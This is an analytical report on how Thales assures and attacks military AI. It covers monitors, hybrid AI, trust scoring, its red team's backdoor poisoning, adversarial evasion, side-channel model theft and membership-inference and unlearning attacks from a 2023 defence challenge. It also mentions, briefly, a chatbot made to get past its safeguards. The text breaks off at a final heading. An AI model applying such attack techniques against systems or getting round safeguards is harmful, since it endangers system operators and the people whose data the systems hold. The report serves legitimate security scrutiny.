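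A model is supposed to keep its expected performance, such as 99.9% correct predictions, throughout its domain and over time, but Kaakai and Raffi (2023) say this is very difficult in practice. They propose combining several monitors that work over different time scales. A slow monitor could in principle catch what a fast one misses, for instance that the recogniser has marked half as many tanks this week as last week. Someone then has to work out whether the enemy has hidden its tanks or withdrawn them.

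According to Delseny and colleagues, the backup is usually worse at the job, because engineers generally use machine learning where no other method performs as well. A second learned model might perform as well, but if its training pictures also showed only uncovered tanks, it could miss covered tanks too. On a small drone, the monitor also takes power and computing time from the function it protects. Thales adds that a swarm of drones needs monitoring as a group, with coordinated decisions, since each drone could be working normally while the swarm is not.

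### The case for hybrid AI

If testing and monitoring both depend on what the designers thought to describe, it makes sense to rely less on examples. Erman's argument that hybrid AI gets at causes as well as correlations also supports this. According to FutureCIO's *Thales chief scientist*, he holds that "ordinary" AI does not work in critical systems, because wrong decisions there can have a significant impact.

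The engineering paper argues that machine learning and symbolic AI have complementary strengths. Engineers choose where to combine them. For example, geometry or physical equations might constrain what a model learns, or a set of rules might process the model's output. Engineers can then test the learned part on data and use formal methods (mathematical proofs about a program or set of rules) to check that the symbolic part is consistent.

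This reduces how much engineers have to prove by testing. If the system has a rule that no ground vehicle can move at 400 km/h, engineers don't need 30,000 pictures to show that it will never report one that does. But the system will still miss a camouflaged tank unless someone supplies relevant knowledge, such as the physics of how a running engine's heat might reveal the tank to a thermal camera.

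Adding symbolic AI creates further work in qualification and testing. Thales concedes that advanced reasoning engines, unlike simple rule-based programs, can be hard to qualify under existing frameworks. It also says testing how the learned and symbolic parts interact will need "innovative strategies", which suggests engineers have no settled method yet.

There is little measured evidence. At the Singapore briefing, Thales executives showed a radar classifier that they said improved drone identification by 35% and cut false alarms from birds and urban clutter by 70%, according to Computer Weekly's article on hybrid AI at Thales. Neither figure comes with a baseline. If the older classifier identified 60 drones in 100, a 35% improvement could mean 81 or 95, depending on whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. A 70% cut in false alarms could leave an airport with three a day or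 300, depending on how many it had before.

Even with a baseline, the figures would not show what the hybrid design contributed, because a better classifier may have had more training data. To separate the two effects, Thales would have to train one version with the physics and one without it on the same data, then compare them on birds, drones and weather absent from that data. An outsider could then see whether the added knowledge helps in cases the training examples don't cover, as it should if Erman's argument is right.

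### Giving trust a score

These steps produce results in different units, such as misses per 10,000, milliseconds and false alarms a day. Trustworthiness itself has no unit, as Mattioli and her co-authors concede, because it is not a physical property that engineers can compare with a reference, as they can compare a mass with the kilogram. This makes it hard to give customers a single figure for how far to trust the system, though they might reasonably ask for one.

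Confiance.ai worked on the recommended alternative, a separate score for each attribute. It identified indicators and evaluation methods for attributes such as accuracy, robustness and explainability, and worked on a way to combine the results. An aircraft system may need different attributes from a car or a medical device.

Each indicator can mislead on its own. For reliability, Thales mentions Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much several raters agree beyond chance. Raters can agree closely and still be wrong, as three copies of a recogniser would if they all missed the same camouflaged tanks.

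Combining the scores requires another judgement about how much weight to give each one. Suppose recogniser A scores 0.96 for accuracy and 0.60 for robustness, while recogniser B scores 0.86 and 0.80. If accuracy counts for 70% of the total, A wins by 0.852 to 0.842. If the two count equally, B wins by 0.83 to 0.78. A high accuracy score can also make up for an unacceptable robustness score in the total, so a buyer would do better to set a minimum for each attribute before looking at any total.

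Thales has tried the approach on a system that detects objects in aerial images, according to CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* (2024). The company used synthetic images to improve its training data, and used the programme's trust attributes and scores to evaluate and monitor performance. CEA-List gives no scores for Thales, but for the industrial-gas company Air Liquide it reports a precision above 98% for a system that counts gas bottles in bad weather. CEA, Thales and Air Liquide were all founding members of Confiance.ai, so the 98% figure comes from within the programme.

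## What does Thales's red team attack, and what has it shown?

Most of the checks in the W deal with accidents, such as fog or a gap in the training pictures. Thales also employs a red team, called the AI Friendly Hackers, that attacks AI systems so that colleagues can repair the weaknesses it finds.

### The team and the Battle Box

A Thales press release from November 2023, *French MoD challenge*, places the team at ThereSIS, a company laboratory in Palaiseau, south of Paris. Katarzyna Kapusta, who has a doctorate in applied cryptography, led the team in September 2024, according to Mauriac (2024) in *Securing AI*. The programme of a conference held a year later, IP Paris' *Rencontres Cybersécurité et Défense* (2025), still lists her as its head. Thales gives no headcount for the team, but five people signed the slides on its best-known result. In November 2024 Thales said that cortAIx,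 which the team had joined, had more than 600 AI researchers and engineers, 150 of them in the Saclay research cluster.

The red team's stated aim, according to Thales's slide deck *AI Friendly Hackers*, is to explore "intrinsic AI vulnerabilities" and develop better countermeasures. These vulnerabilities come from the way a model learns, so a conventional security check, which looks for things like stolen passwords and unpatched software, would miss them.

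In an undated Thales interview, *The artificial intelligence on which the critical systems that we develop*, David Sadek describes the red team's work as a battery of "crash tests". Its hackers attack an algorithm, usually a neural network, and then recommend countermeasures. At the time of the interview, they were also building a suite of tools called the Battle Box. Sadek calls the crash-test laboratory "an integral part of the certification process for our AI-based systems".

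That claim needs qualifying, because the hackers can add evidence to a certification file but can't certify a system themselves. Sadek doesn't name any product whose certification used their results, or any authority that accepted them. He also concedes in the same interview that there is still no sure-fire way to validate a machine-learning system.

The purpose of the Battle Box is also unclear. In November 2023 Thales presented it as a set of countermeasures in four parts, and a year later as a toolbox for assessing how well a system resists attack. It may well be both, so a customer who hears that Thales has used it on a product should ask whether the team attacked the product, protected it or did both.

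### Four kinds of attack and the defences against them

In its position paper, Thales lists seven attacks and, separately, nine defences. The table groups the main ones and pairs attacks with defences according to what each defence does. The last column is based on the 2023 release.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Defences Thales lists | Part of the Battle Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning and backdoors | Corrupts the training data | Data sanitisation, backdoor detection | Training |
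| Altered inputs (evasion) | Changes what the finished model receives | Adversarial training | Evade |
| Extraction of training data | Works out what the model learned from | Federated learning, cryptography | Privacy |
| Model theft | Copies the model | Model watermarking | IP |

Poisoning corrupts a model's training data. Suppose an attacker slips 100 pictures into a training set of 10,000, each showing a tank with a small yellow square on its turret and labelled "lorry". The finished model recognises ordinary tanks as well as it would have without those pictures, so tests without yellow squares won't reveal the problem. The attacker then paints yellow squares on its own tanks, and the model takes them for lorries. This kind of hidden trigger, known only to the attacker, is called a backdoor. Cruder poisoning makes the model less accurate overall.

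Data sanitisation means searching the training set for wrong or suspicious items, and backdoor detection means examining the finished model for triggers. A person who looked at the 100 pictures would spot the wrong labels at once, but someone has to look, and an army with few pictures of an opponent's newest tank may take them from any source.

Evasion attacks alter a model's input and leave the model unchanged. The Friendly Hackers wrote an AI program that slightly changes the colour values of chosen pixels, for example to make a recognition model classify a tank as an ambulance. Changes too small for a person to notice can work because each one slightly raises the "ambulance" score, and the effects add up across the image's millions of colour values. Thales says the team has also built generic attacks that fool recognition models from several publishers. If so, an enemy who has never had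 a copy of Thales's model could still use another model to prepare an attack against it.

To edit pixels, however, an attacker has to get between the camera and the recogniser, and anyone who can do that inside a fighter's targeting pod has already broken into the aircraft. The team also demonstrates patches, which are patterns printed or painted on the vehicle. These need no such access, but they have to fool the recogniser as the aircraft moves and the angle and light change. Thales gives no success rates for either kind of attack. An attacker could also use the same technique to make an ambulance look like a tank.

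In adversarial training, engineers alter images, label them correctly and train the model on them. This works best against the kinds of alteration the engineers thought to produce, a weakness it shares with the operational design domain.

Model theft is a particular worry for equipment that can fall into enemy hands. With the Confiance.ai programme, the team developed ways to watermark a model with a hidden pattern that lets the owner recognise copies. A marked model makes the same mistakes as an unmarked one, so the watermark can help prove authenticity but not reliability, although Thales says it guarantees "authenticity and reliability". It also doesn't stop an enemy from using a stolen copy, so it is more useful against a commercial rival, whom Thales could take to court.

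Another Thales laboratory has shown that a thief may not need to open the software to steal a model's parameters. Thales' *Physical hacking* describes an attack presented in November 2023 by the company's ITSEF, a security-evaluation laboratory accredited by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. Its staff measured a chip's electromagnetic radiation while it classified images thousands of times, then trained a second AI to work out the model's secret parameters from the patterns. With the stolen parameters, they could alter an image of a handwritten 7 so that the chip read it as a 5.

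The Friendly Hackers also test generative AI, and Thales says they got a commercial chatbot to produce content that its safeguards should have blocked.

### How membership inference works

The simplest form of data extraction is membership inference, working out whether a given item was in a model's training set. It is possible because a model usually fits its training examples a little better than new ones, so it tends to give a more confident answer for a photograph it was trained on.

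Suppose a border agency trains a face-recognition model on 100 photographs from a secret watchlist. An attacker who can use the model has those 100 photographs mixed with 100 others from the same archive, and wants to know who is on the list. He runs all 200 through the model and marks the ones that get a very confident answer. He marks 60 of the people on the list and 20 of the others.

His true positive rate is 60% and his false positive rate is 20%. The difference, 0.40, is the attacker's advantage. If he had marked people by tossing a coin, both rates would be about 50% and the advantage about zero. He correctly marked 60 people and correctly left out 80, so he is right about 140 out of 200, an accuracy of 70%.

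Accuracy can hide a serious leak. If the attacker accepts only the most extreme answers, he might mark only ten people, all of them on the list. His accuracy falls to 55% and his advantage to 0.10, which is close to guessing, but he has exposed ten people without wrongly naming anyone. Microsoft ranked the entries in its membership-inference competition by the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%, because a realistic attacker wants to be confident about the people he names.

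### The 2023 challenge

The DGA set a challenge on this subject in 2023, ahead of a conference on AI for defence in Rennes that November. The fullest account comes from the winners, Héliou, Thouvenot and colleagues (2024), whose slides for *AI Friendly Hacker* describe each attempt, including the ones that failed.

The data came from FGVC-Aircraft, a public collection of 10,200 photographs of aircraft in 70 families, such as the Boeing 737 and the DC-8. The DGA gave the teams a trained image classifier called the "export model", which was a standard ResNet-50 network. From May to September, each team could submit two sets of answers a month for each of two tasks, and the organisers updated a leaderboard after every submission.

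Task A was membership inference. The teams received 1,600 photographs and had to identify which ones the DGA had used to train the model. They knew that it had used exactly half.

Héliou and colleagues began with the simplest attack, which marked as training data every photograph that the model classified correctly. This scored 56%. The model classified 96% of its training photographs and 84% of the others correctly. These were the attack's true and false positive rates, so its advantage was only 0.12. Even so, ten of the 39 submissions in the task scored lower.

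The team then trained about a hundred shadow models, which imitate the target but are trained on data the attacker knows. They used these to study how a model behaves on photographs it has trained on, then looked for the same signs in the export model. This worked on a shadow model they had held back, where they scored 66%, but not on the export model, where they scored 56% again. They concluded that the shadow models were too similar to one another and not close enough to the target, and trained new ones with more varied settings.

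The next attack, a published method called LiRA, treats each photograph separately. For a photograph of a Boeing 717, for example, shadow models that trained on it might give a score of around 9, and those that did not might give around 6. If the export model gives 8.4, it probably trained on the photograph. An easy photograph would get a 9 from every model, so its score would reveal nothing, but the crude attack would have marked it as a training photograph anyway. LiRA scored 61%.

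LiRA needs only the model's answers. The team's next attack also used the model's internal numbers to estimate how strongly each photograph had shaped its behaviour on other pictures of the same family, and scored 64%. Finally, the team trained five classifiers on the results of both attacks and combined their votes, which scored 65%.

| Task | Attempt | Accuracy | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
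| A | Mark every correctly classified photograph | 56% | 0.12 |
| A | First set of shadow models | 56% | 0.12 |
| A | LiRA | 61% | 0.22 |
| A | Influence of each photograph | 64% | 0.28 |
| A | Both, with five classifiers voting | 65% | 0.30 |
| B | Compare the model's internal grouping of images | 70% | |
| B | The same, plus speed of relearning | 100% | |

The winning score is well above the 47% to 53% that someone guessing on 1,600 photographs would almost always get. The last increase, from 64% to 65%, is about 16 photographs and could be chance, especially because the teams could adjust their methods after each score.

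Thales's public description overstates the result. Its November 2023 release says the team "successfully determined which images had been used" to create the application. Another version, Defence Leaders' *French MOD Challenge*, says "some of the images", which is closer to the result. If the team marked 800 photographs, as the rules invited it to, about 280 of those marks were wrong.

Identifying training pictures would also be harder outside a contest, because they would seldom make up half of the candidates. Suppose an intelligence service has 10,000 pictures, 100 of which were in the training set, and achieves a true positive rate of 65% and a false positive rate of 35%. It would correctly mark 65 pictures as training data and wrongly mark 3,465. But an intelligence service might have more time and computing power than the contestants, and it could keep only its most confident answers.

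Task B concerned machine unlearning, altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. According to a conference abstract by Héliou, Morisse and colleagues (2024), which has the same title as the slides, the DGA first trained a "sovereign" model that included certain sensitive families of aircraft. It then replaced those families with others and refined the result into the export model. Using only the export model's internal numbers, the teams had to say which families on a given list the DGA had used to train the sovereign model.

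The Friendly Hackers scored 70% at first and 100% in the end. The whole collection has only 70 families, so this result rests on far fewer answers than Task A's 1,600. Still, the chance of guessing even 20 yes-or-no answers correctly is about one in a million.

Thales came first in both tasks and says about a dozen teams took part. Its own team counted ten competitors in Task A and three in Task B.

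### Why a model that has "unlearned" an aircraft can still reveal it

When a network learns to recognise a DC-8, it turns each photograph into a long list of numbers and learns to give similar lists to photographs of the same aircraft family. The features that determine these numbers, such as the shape of the nose or the position of the engines, are spread across the network and also help it recognise other aircraft. An engineer therefore can't remove the DC-8 by deleting one part of the network.

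Engineers can remove the label "DC-8" and keep training the network on other aircraft families. The network then never answers "DC-8", so its measured accuracy on DC-8s is zero. But the further training only has to make the network good at the remaining families, so it may still group DC-8 images together internally.

To get the 70% figure, the team ran photographs of each candidate family through the export model and measured how closely they clustered on the map. It then compared the result with those from shadow models, some trained on the family and some not.

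It then resumed the training and added the missing families back. The model should relearn a family it has seen before faster than it would learn a new one. For example, if models that have never seen a DC-8 need 50 rounds of training to recognise four out of five, and the export model needs 20, the DC-8 was probably in the sovereign model. The comparison with models that have never seen the aircraft matters because some aircraft are easy to learn, such as those that resemble one the model has kept. Combined with the map, the speed of relearning identified every family correctly.

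Thales illustrates the danger with a drone. The drone has to learn its own army's aircraft to identify them as friendly, and the army then erases them from the model in case the drone is lost. The example doesn't quite work, because once they are erased, the drone can no longer identify them as friendly. The export case is more convincing. Suppose a country trains a recogniser on recordings of another country's fighters, erases them from the model, and sells it to that country. If the buyer can show that the original model was trained on its fighters, it learns that the seller has been collecting recordings of them.

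The attack gave a yes or no answer for each family on a list that the organisers supplied, using a public collection of photographs to test them. Thales's position paper describes the 2023 result as "identification and extraction of training data", but "extraction" overstates what the team did, because the attack did not recover any pictures.

A well-understood way to make a model forget sensitive data is to retrain it from scratch without that data. Google's *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge* (2023) describes this as effective and harmless to performance but inefficient, whereas adding random noise to the model's parameters causes forgetting but makes the model less useful. Google also notes that researchers measure forgetting inconsistently, and some check only accuracy on the forgotten examples. The DGA's export model shows why checking accuracy alone isn't enough.

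Cost is hardly an obstacle to retraining a model of this size from scratch, since the Friendly Hackers trained about a hundred similar models just to attack this one. Retraining becomes expensive with much larger models, or when a supplier needs a separate version for every export customer. It also would not have helped in Task A, because a retrained model can still leak which permitted photographs it was trained on.

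Thales suggested encrypting the model as one possible answer to both tasks. Encryption would stop someone who finds a drone from copying the model file, but the chip has to use the real parameters while it runs, and ITSEF read them from the chip's radiation at that moment. Federated learning and cryptography protect the data mainly during training, by keeping it on separate devices or hiding it from the other participants. The finished model can still leak that data. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect a model, so it addresses the leak more directly, but it isn't on Thales's list of defences.

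The team reported that the challenge led to a new research topic, an internship and two pending patents. In *Lab of the Future* (2025), a guide to demonstrations at its Paris-Saclay laboratories, Thales says the Friendly Hackers are working on methods to secure models, including those for export, "structurally" against leaks of training data. A year after the team defeated one form of unlearning, Thales still listed unlearning among the countermeasures it develops. Finding a flaw is a good reason to look for a better method, but Thales has not published test results for one.

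### Later contests

In November 2024 the team took part in a challenge from France's Defence Innovation Agency (AID) to detect AI-generated images. Its entry combined several detectors, each of which scores an image for authenticity. Thales announced that the entry worked but gave no error rate or ranking.

The defence ministry's next contest was closer to the team's main work. The AID and COMCYBER, the French military's cyber command, asked companies and laboratories for ways to protect AI systems and detect attacks on them. More than ten entered. According to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a jury that included experts from the DGA and AMIAD gave prizes to two on 30 April 2025. The ministry did not name the other entrants, so it is unclear whether Thales was among them.

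One prize went to PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up founded in 2024, according to ActuIA's *PRISM Eval and CEA-List, Winners of the AI Security Challenge*. Its tool tests whether language models produce dangerous content or leak sensitive information. The other winner was CEA-List, a laboratory of the French atomic energy commission, with two tools for image classifiers. PyRAT proves mathematically that no alteration within a given small range can change the classifier's answer, and PARTICUL scores how closely a new image resembles familiar ones, which helps against patches. Such a proof would be better evidence that a classifier resists the tank-and-ambulance attack than any number of failed attempts to carry it out, but only for alterations within that range.

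So the ministry can find capable testers outside Thales, though one of them, the CEA, signed a three-year partnership on generative AI with the company ten months before the prize (Thales, 2024).

### What an in-house team can establish

Thales justifies doing this work itself by its combination of skills, which lets it build defences as well as find weaknesses. In the position paper, it says that its AI and cybersecurity experts define protective architectures together, and that the hackers' job includes proposing defences for AI that Thales develops. In the 2023 release, it adds that it knows both AI and its customers' work well enough to put those defences into its systems.

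Another argument, which Thales does not spell out, is that its own staff can work with secret data and the inside of a model without sending either to another company. In the challenge, the attack that used the model's internal numbers scored 64% and the one that used only its answers scored 61%, which suggests that access to the inside of a model helps. A real enemy may have less access, so an insider's test can be more severe.

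The team's access does not make it independent, because it belongs to the company that sells the systems it attacks, and that company decides what to publish. The team also produces countermeasures that Thales offers to customers, which gives it a reason to publicise weaknesses in AI generally, but not weaknesses in Thales's own products. ITSEF belongs to Thales too, but ANSSI has accredited it to carry out evaluations before certification. Thales claims no such accreditation for the Friendly Hackers.

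The team's public work concerns other people's models: the DGA's aircraft classifier, image recognisers from several publishers and a commercial chatbot. Thales's accounts of the team mention no Thales product that was changed, delayed or withdrawn because of its attacks. This omission is weak evidence either way, because a company would be foolish to describe a weakness it had fixed in a targeting pod while older pods were still flying. But Thales could give some figures without helping an enemy, such as how many products the team tested in a year, how many needed changes and how long the repairs took. In February 2026, AI Magazine's *Thales in the UK* (2026) carried the company's description of the crash tests as current practice, again without results.

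A clean result is also less reassuring than it sounds. The team's first shadow models did no better than the crudest attack on Task A, and its first attempt at Task B got almost a third of the answers wrong. If the testers had stopped there, they would have reported a fairly small leak. Because they kept attacking the same model, they later identified every family. A customer therefore learns little from hearing that a system survived the crash tests without also knowing how long the attackers spent, what access they had and which attacks they tried.

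The attackers in all this work are people outside the system who corrupt its data, alter its inputs or steal it. Thales's list doesn't include faults that arise inside a model without an attacker. Even for the attacks it does include, the team has to imagine what an enemy would do, and it shares training, tools and colleagues with the engineers whose work it tests. The DGA's challenge avoided some of these problems because the agency built the model, let competing teams attack it for five months, set the questions and scored the answers. The agency could do the same with a version of a Thales recogniser trained on unclassified pictures, with Thales's own hackers as one of several teams.

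## What is cortAIx, and what has it put into service?

Thales's AI staff, including the Friendly Hackers, now work in cortAIx. Patrice Caine, the company's chairman and chief executive, announced the unit on 28 March 2024 at an AI press day. In the launch release, Thales called it an "AI accelerator" that would bring together the company's AI work in research, sensors and systems.

Most of what the release lists already existed. Thales had more than 600 AI experts and about 100 doctoral students, and it had been putting AI into critical systems for ten years. Only the name and the single organisation, for people who had worked in separate parts of the company, were new. LeMagIT's *IA de défense : Naval Group se rapproche de Thales* calls 2024 a "(re)launch", which seems about right. The release gives the company's total research spending, close to €4 billion a year, but no budget for cortAIx.

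By 2026 Thales counted more than 800 specialists, 500 of them in France. The increase roughly matches the 200 posts that Thales announced in early 2025 for a British branch. Thales described these once as "new" specialists and elsewhere as roles the branch would "sustain", so some may also be existing staff rather than new hires.

### From the laboratory to an aircraft pod

The unit has three parts. cortAIx Labs, based at Saclay near Paris, does research. cortAIx Factory turns AI tools and applications into industrial products for uses such as mission planning, air traffic management and drone control. cortAIx Sensors works on AI for sonar, radar, radio and optronics, meaning cameras, lasers and other optical equipment.

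Target detection in the TALIOS pod is a good example of how work moves between them. Thales has not published which part did what, and the research began before cortAIx existed, so the division below is inferred from each part's purpose.

A Rafale crew normally searches the pod's images for vehicles by eye. To automate the search inside the pod, Thales needed a network that finds vehicles and a low-power chip to run it, so its AI laboratory developed the Thales Neural Processor. For such a product, Factory would mainly contribute the tools that engineers use to train and update the detector. The optronics engineers then have to fit the detector and processor into the pod and present the results in the cockpit. Thales studied the display with military crews and simulators. The crew sees the detected objects on a screen, confirms what they are and decides what to do.

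The pod is already in use, but according to Thales's June catalogue of its AI products (Thales, 2026), this AI function is due to arrive with the "upcoming" F4-3 standard, a new version of the Rafale's equipment and software. Thales also wrote about the function in the future tense in March 2024. France has ordered 21 more pods, but the order does not show that the AI has passed any test.

Thales says the function is "100 times faster". In the launch release, this seems to mean faster than analysts on the ground, who had examined the images until then. On a web page about the same event, Thales (2024) compares the AI with "the current manual search system", and the catalogue does the same. Neither comparison includes the time the crew needs to check the results. Suppose a crew takes 100 seconds to search an image by eye, and the detector takes one second. If the detector marks 20 objects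 and the crew spends five seconds checking each, the job still takes 101 seconds. With four marks, it takes 21. The gain depends heavily on how many false marks the detector makes, and Thales does not publish that number.

### New sites and partners

After Britain, Thales listed cortAIx teams in Canada and Singapore, and in January 2026 it opened one in Germany. Thales (2026) counted the German team as the fifth. In a June 2026 paper, the company lists the United Arab Emirates but not Germany. The two lists together cover six countries. The teams share some software and build the rest for local customers who want "sovereign" AI.

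The German team's programme includes AI systems that "act autonomously and make independent decisions" in security-critical environments. One application is autonomous cyber-defence, where software might cut off a suspicious connection before anyone has looked at it. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 launch release, which says end users "remain the final decision-makers at all times". An exception for cyber-defence may be sensible, since an attack can spread through a network within seconds, but Thales has not said how far the exception extends.

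The first large partnership, announced in June 2024, was with the CEA on generative AI. Thales brings its knowledge of defence customers, and the CEA brings research on models that handle text, images, sound and electromagnetic signals. They plan to use these models for intelligence reports and in coalition command posts, where a model could turn an officer's request into a sequence of actions and translate technical terms between languages. The partnership also gives the CEA a way to get its research into military products. In Britain, Thales works with Faculty AI, a company that applies AI for governments and defence clients, to turn research into products, starting with pattern analysis for maritime security.

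Dassault Aviation, which owns a large part of Thales, signed an agreement with cortAIx in November 2025. According to Dassault Aviation (2025), they will develop AI for crewed and uncrewed aircraft, covering observation, situation analysis, decision-making, planning and control. The agreement gives Dassault AI suited to the combat aircraft it designs and Thales a place in the programmes that will define them. The announcement includes no budget, product or delivery date.

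Naval Group, which builds the French navy's ships and submarines, took a 20% stake in cortAIx France in February 2026. *Sovereign AI center to be established for naval defense systems in France* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it also joined the unit's governance. Naval Group's technical director, Éric Papin, told LeMagIT that the company wanted to approve cortAIx's technical and strategic choices. As a shareholder with a seat, it can ask questions that an ordinary buyer can't, but it also has an interest in selling the results. In return, Thales gets naval expertise, ships to put its AI on and a financial commitment that depends on what their joint customers need.

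The two companies planned a centre at Ollioules, near Toulon, starting with about fifteen people. Their first project concerns how a ship identifies and stops missiles or drone swarms at close range. Papin said he wanted results aboard a ship in service before the end of 2026, probably a frigate. This is one of the few promises about cortAIx that can be checked soon.

The newest agreement is further from combat. In October 2026 Thales and Cohere, a Canadian company that makes language models, announced that they would bring AI agents into maintenance and support for the Royal Canadian Navy. The agents will coordinate routine work under human oversight, which should reduce the navy's paperwork and make more ships available. The agreement gives Cohere a military customer and lets Thales offer more under a support contract it has held since 2017.

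### Counter-drone defence

PARADE is a system that detects, identifies and stops drones. Its AI filters out birds and other false alarms, identifies a drone's type and size, and directs cameras and radars to follow it. It also estimates the threat, plans the response, helps guide the interceptor and checks whether the interceptor destroyed the drone.

Of the systems described here, PARADE has the strongest claim to be in service. According to the catalogue, it has protected major sports events in France since 2024. Thales says the AI makes the decision loop five times faster. Suppose a drone is 2,000 metres away and approaching at 20 metres a second. If operators took 50 seconds to decide, it would be 1,000 metres away when they acted, compared with 1,800 metres if they took 10 seconds.

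Thales also writes that PARADE "proved its ability" to improve detection and neutralisation. Two years of use are good evidence that crews can operate it and that its false alarms are at least tolerable. They are weaker evidence about how many drones it misses, because nobody can count missed drones unless another sensor caught them or testers flew some on purpose, and Thales gives no such count.

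### Air-defence optimisation

Unlike a recogniser, the AI optimisers for air and missile defence take objects that radars have already detected and work out which sensor should follow each one and which weapon could reach it. With eight incoming missiles and five launchers, there are 390,625 ways to assign a launcher to each missile. A person can't compare them in the time available, and the best answer changes when a launcher runs out of interceptors or a radar is jammed.

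Thales says the optimisers manage hundreds of tasks in less than a second, some in under a tenth of a second, and make cueing ten times faster. Cueing means using one sensor's detection to direct another sensor or a weapon. Thales is still developing the optimisers in EISNET, a European Commission project that it coordinates, and plans a full-scale demonstration in 2028. For now they run in a test laboratory and on a digital copy of a radar.

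An optimiser is in one respect easier to test than a tank recogniser, because engineers can define a good plan and compare the optimiser's fast answer with the best plan that a slower program finds for the same simulated attack. They can also check that no plan breaks a fixed rule. But the optimiser relies on the list of targets it receives. If a radar misidentifies a decoy as a missile, the optimiser will assign an interceptor to the decoy, and a test of the planning alone would not reveal the error.

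### HexaForce

HexaForce, which Thales announced in September 2026, is command software for operations that combine land, air, sea, space and cyber forces. It adds AI functions to an army's existing command systems. It writes situation reports and converts orders from one country's message format to another's. It also analyses terrain in seconds instead of hours, according to the catalogue, proposes courses of action, and uses AI agents to prepare targeting missions. Operators choose among the proposals.

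Thales (2026) describes HexaForce as already available and "battle-tested", and says armed forces tested it in June during CWIX, a NATO exercise in Poland for checking whether allies' systems work together. In an interview with Ruitenberg (2026), Patrick Moreau, the Thales vice-president responsible for HexaForce, spoke of advanced discussions with several NATO countries but did not announce a buyer. The product with a record in service is Artemis.IA, an older data platform that the French armed forces have used since 2023. HexaForce draws on lessons from it.

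The June catalogue gives HexaForce the heading "Efficiency increases tenfold". The September release presents the tenfold increase as a goal, with live trials "targeting" a rise from 100 to 1,000 targets processed per day. Moreau also called it a goal, which Thales set with the system's users. The volume goal has to come with a goal for errors, because processing more targets at the same error rate produces more mistakes. If 2% of the targets are wrong, an army has two mistakes a day to catch at 100 targets and 20 at 1,000.

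### What is the unit judged by?

Thales usually describes cortAIx by its size. Besides the head count, it reports over 250 patents and 600 scientific papers since 2020. These figures show that the company is serious about AI research, and the patents suggest that some of that research is new, but they do not show whether a product works.

The number of products is more relevant to customers, but it has not grown. In March 2024 Thales had AI in "over a hundred" products and services. In June 2026 it reported "around a hundred" uses, either already integrated or on their way to deployment. The 2026 figure includes unfinished work, and the catalogue lists some, such as a mission planner for aircraft cockpits due between 2028 and 2030.

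For individual products, the catalogue mostly gives speeds.

| System | Published gain | Status according to Thales |
|---|---|---|
| TALIOS target detection | 100 times faster than manual search | Due with the Rafale's F4-3 standard |
| Patrol-aircraft radar | Target recognition 100 times faster | Demonstrated in 2023, integration planned for 2025 |
| Ground Master air-defence radar | Three times better at telling drones from clutter | AI embedded in the radar |
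| SkyView air command system | Operators classify targets 120 times faster | On offer to customers |
| PARADE counter-drone system | Decision loop five times faster | In use since 2024 |
| Pathmaster mine detection | Sonar analysis up to four times faster | Tested at sea |
| Air-defence optimisers | Cueing ten times faster | Demonstration planned for 2028 |
| HexaForce | Efficiency up tenfold | Announced as available in September 2026 |

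Only the Ground Master figure concerns correctness. It may describe the same kind of improvement as the 70% cut in radar false alarms that Thales executives reported in Singapore, since that cut leaves fewer than a third of the false alarms. But this link is a guess, because Thales does not define "discrimination" here.

Neither the catalogue nor the press releases give a miss rate, a false-alarm rate or independent test results for any of these defence systems. For a civil product, Thales says in the catalogue that newer algorithms have cut fingerprint-matching errors by some 80%, but it does not give the original error rate. Armed forces may well have detailed figures for the military products, and secrecy is a fair reason not to publish them. But, as with the red team's results, secrecy does not explain why Thales publishes so little about who ran the tests and what the company had to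 change.

Outsiders have taken part in some trials. The DGA and the French navy tested the patrol-aircraft radar with Thales in 2023. The same year, Thales won a French defence ministry contest for teams of people and robots, in which three operators controlled 19 drones and ground robots. For the Pathmaster mine-hunting system, a British naval authority certified a level of autonomy at which a vessel operates without a crew on board. This certification covers how the vessel operates, not the share of mines that the sonar software finds.

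The most informative trial could have been that of ANTICIPE, an assistant for command centres. During a NATO exercise in October 2023, ten officers using ANTICIPE formed a shadow headquarters, and evaluators compared them with a regular command of 1,000 people. The catalogue describes this set-up and lists objectives, such as cutting a 24-hour decision cycle to minutes and handling 100 times more information. It does not report which headquarters made better decisions, or whether the ten officers missed anything that the regular command noticed.

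### Arcadia and the pressure to sell speed

Thales is competing for a French command system called Arcadia, which makes speed a selling point. NATO staff began training in 2025 on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's American software for gathering battlefield data and helping commanders find targets. France wants an alternative under its own control. According to Defense News' *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (2026), the French army has developed Arcadia with Thales, Airbus, Safran.AI and the language-model company Mistral AI, and used it in exercises in Romania and France before taking it to CWIX, the NATO exercise.

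Boursorama's *IA de défense : Arcadia, l'écosystème numérique que la France veut faire émerger* describes Arcadia's three layers. The bottom layer is a cloud with large data centres in France and small servers that can go into a command post, ship or vehicle. The middle layer is the Artemis data platform. The top layer is applications, such as targeting and logistics, which the armed forces want several companies to write, much as developers write apps for a phone.

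Thales therefore starts with an advantage in the data layer but has to compete for the rest. La Lettre's *Thales : Patrice Caine joue son va-tout* (2026) values the programme in the billions of euros and names Systematic, a Danish maker of command software, and ChapsVision, a French data company, as rivals. According to Lausson's *Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines* (2026), officials showed Arcadia to the press on 29 September 2026, twelve days after Thales launched HexaForce, and do not expect it in service before the end of 2027. Arcadia will start with messaging and file sharing. Moreau presents HexaForce as a product for all of NATO, so Thales can also sell it to countries that are not waiting for Arcadia.

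Palantir has made the number of targets handled per day the measure that these companies compete on. At a conference, Thierry Seren of Thales said that Palantir's Maven reportedly made it possible to manage thousands of targets a day during the Iran conflict, compared with a few dozen by hand. When a rival advertises thousands, a company has a strong reason to advertise a thousand. No comparable public figure exists for the share of those targets that were correct, so a supplier can hardly win a contract by improving that share.

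Thales also argues for speed alongside others in its industry. It helped write a 53-page report for GICAT, the association of French land-defence companies. The report's main point is that putting military AI into operation has become critical, according to Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire : le GICAT plaide pour un déploiement opérationnel accéléré*.

### Does an accelerator work against slow assurance?

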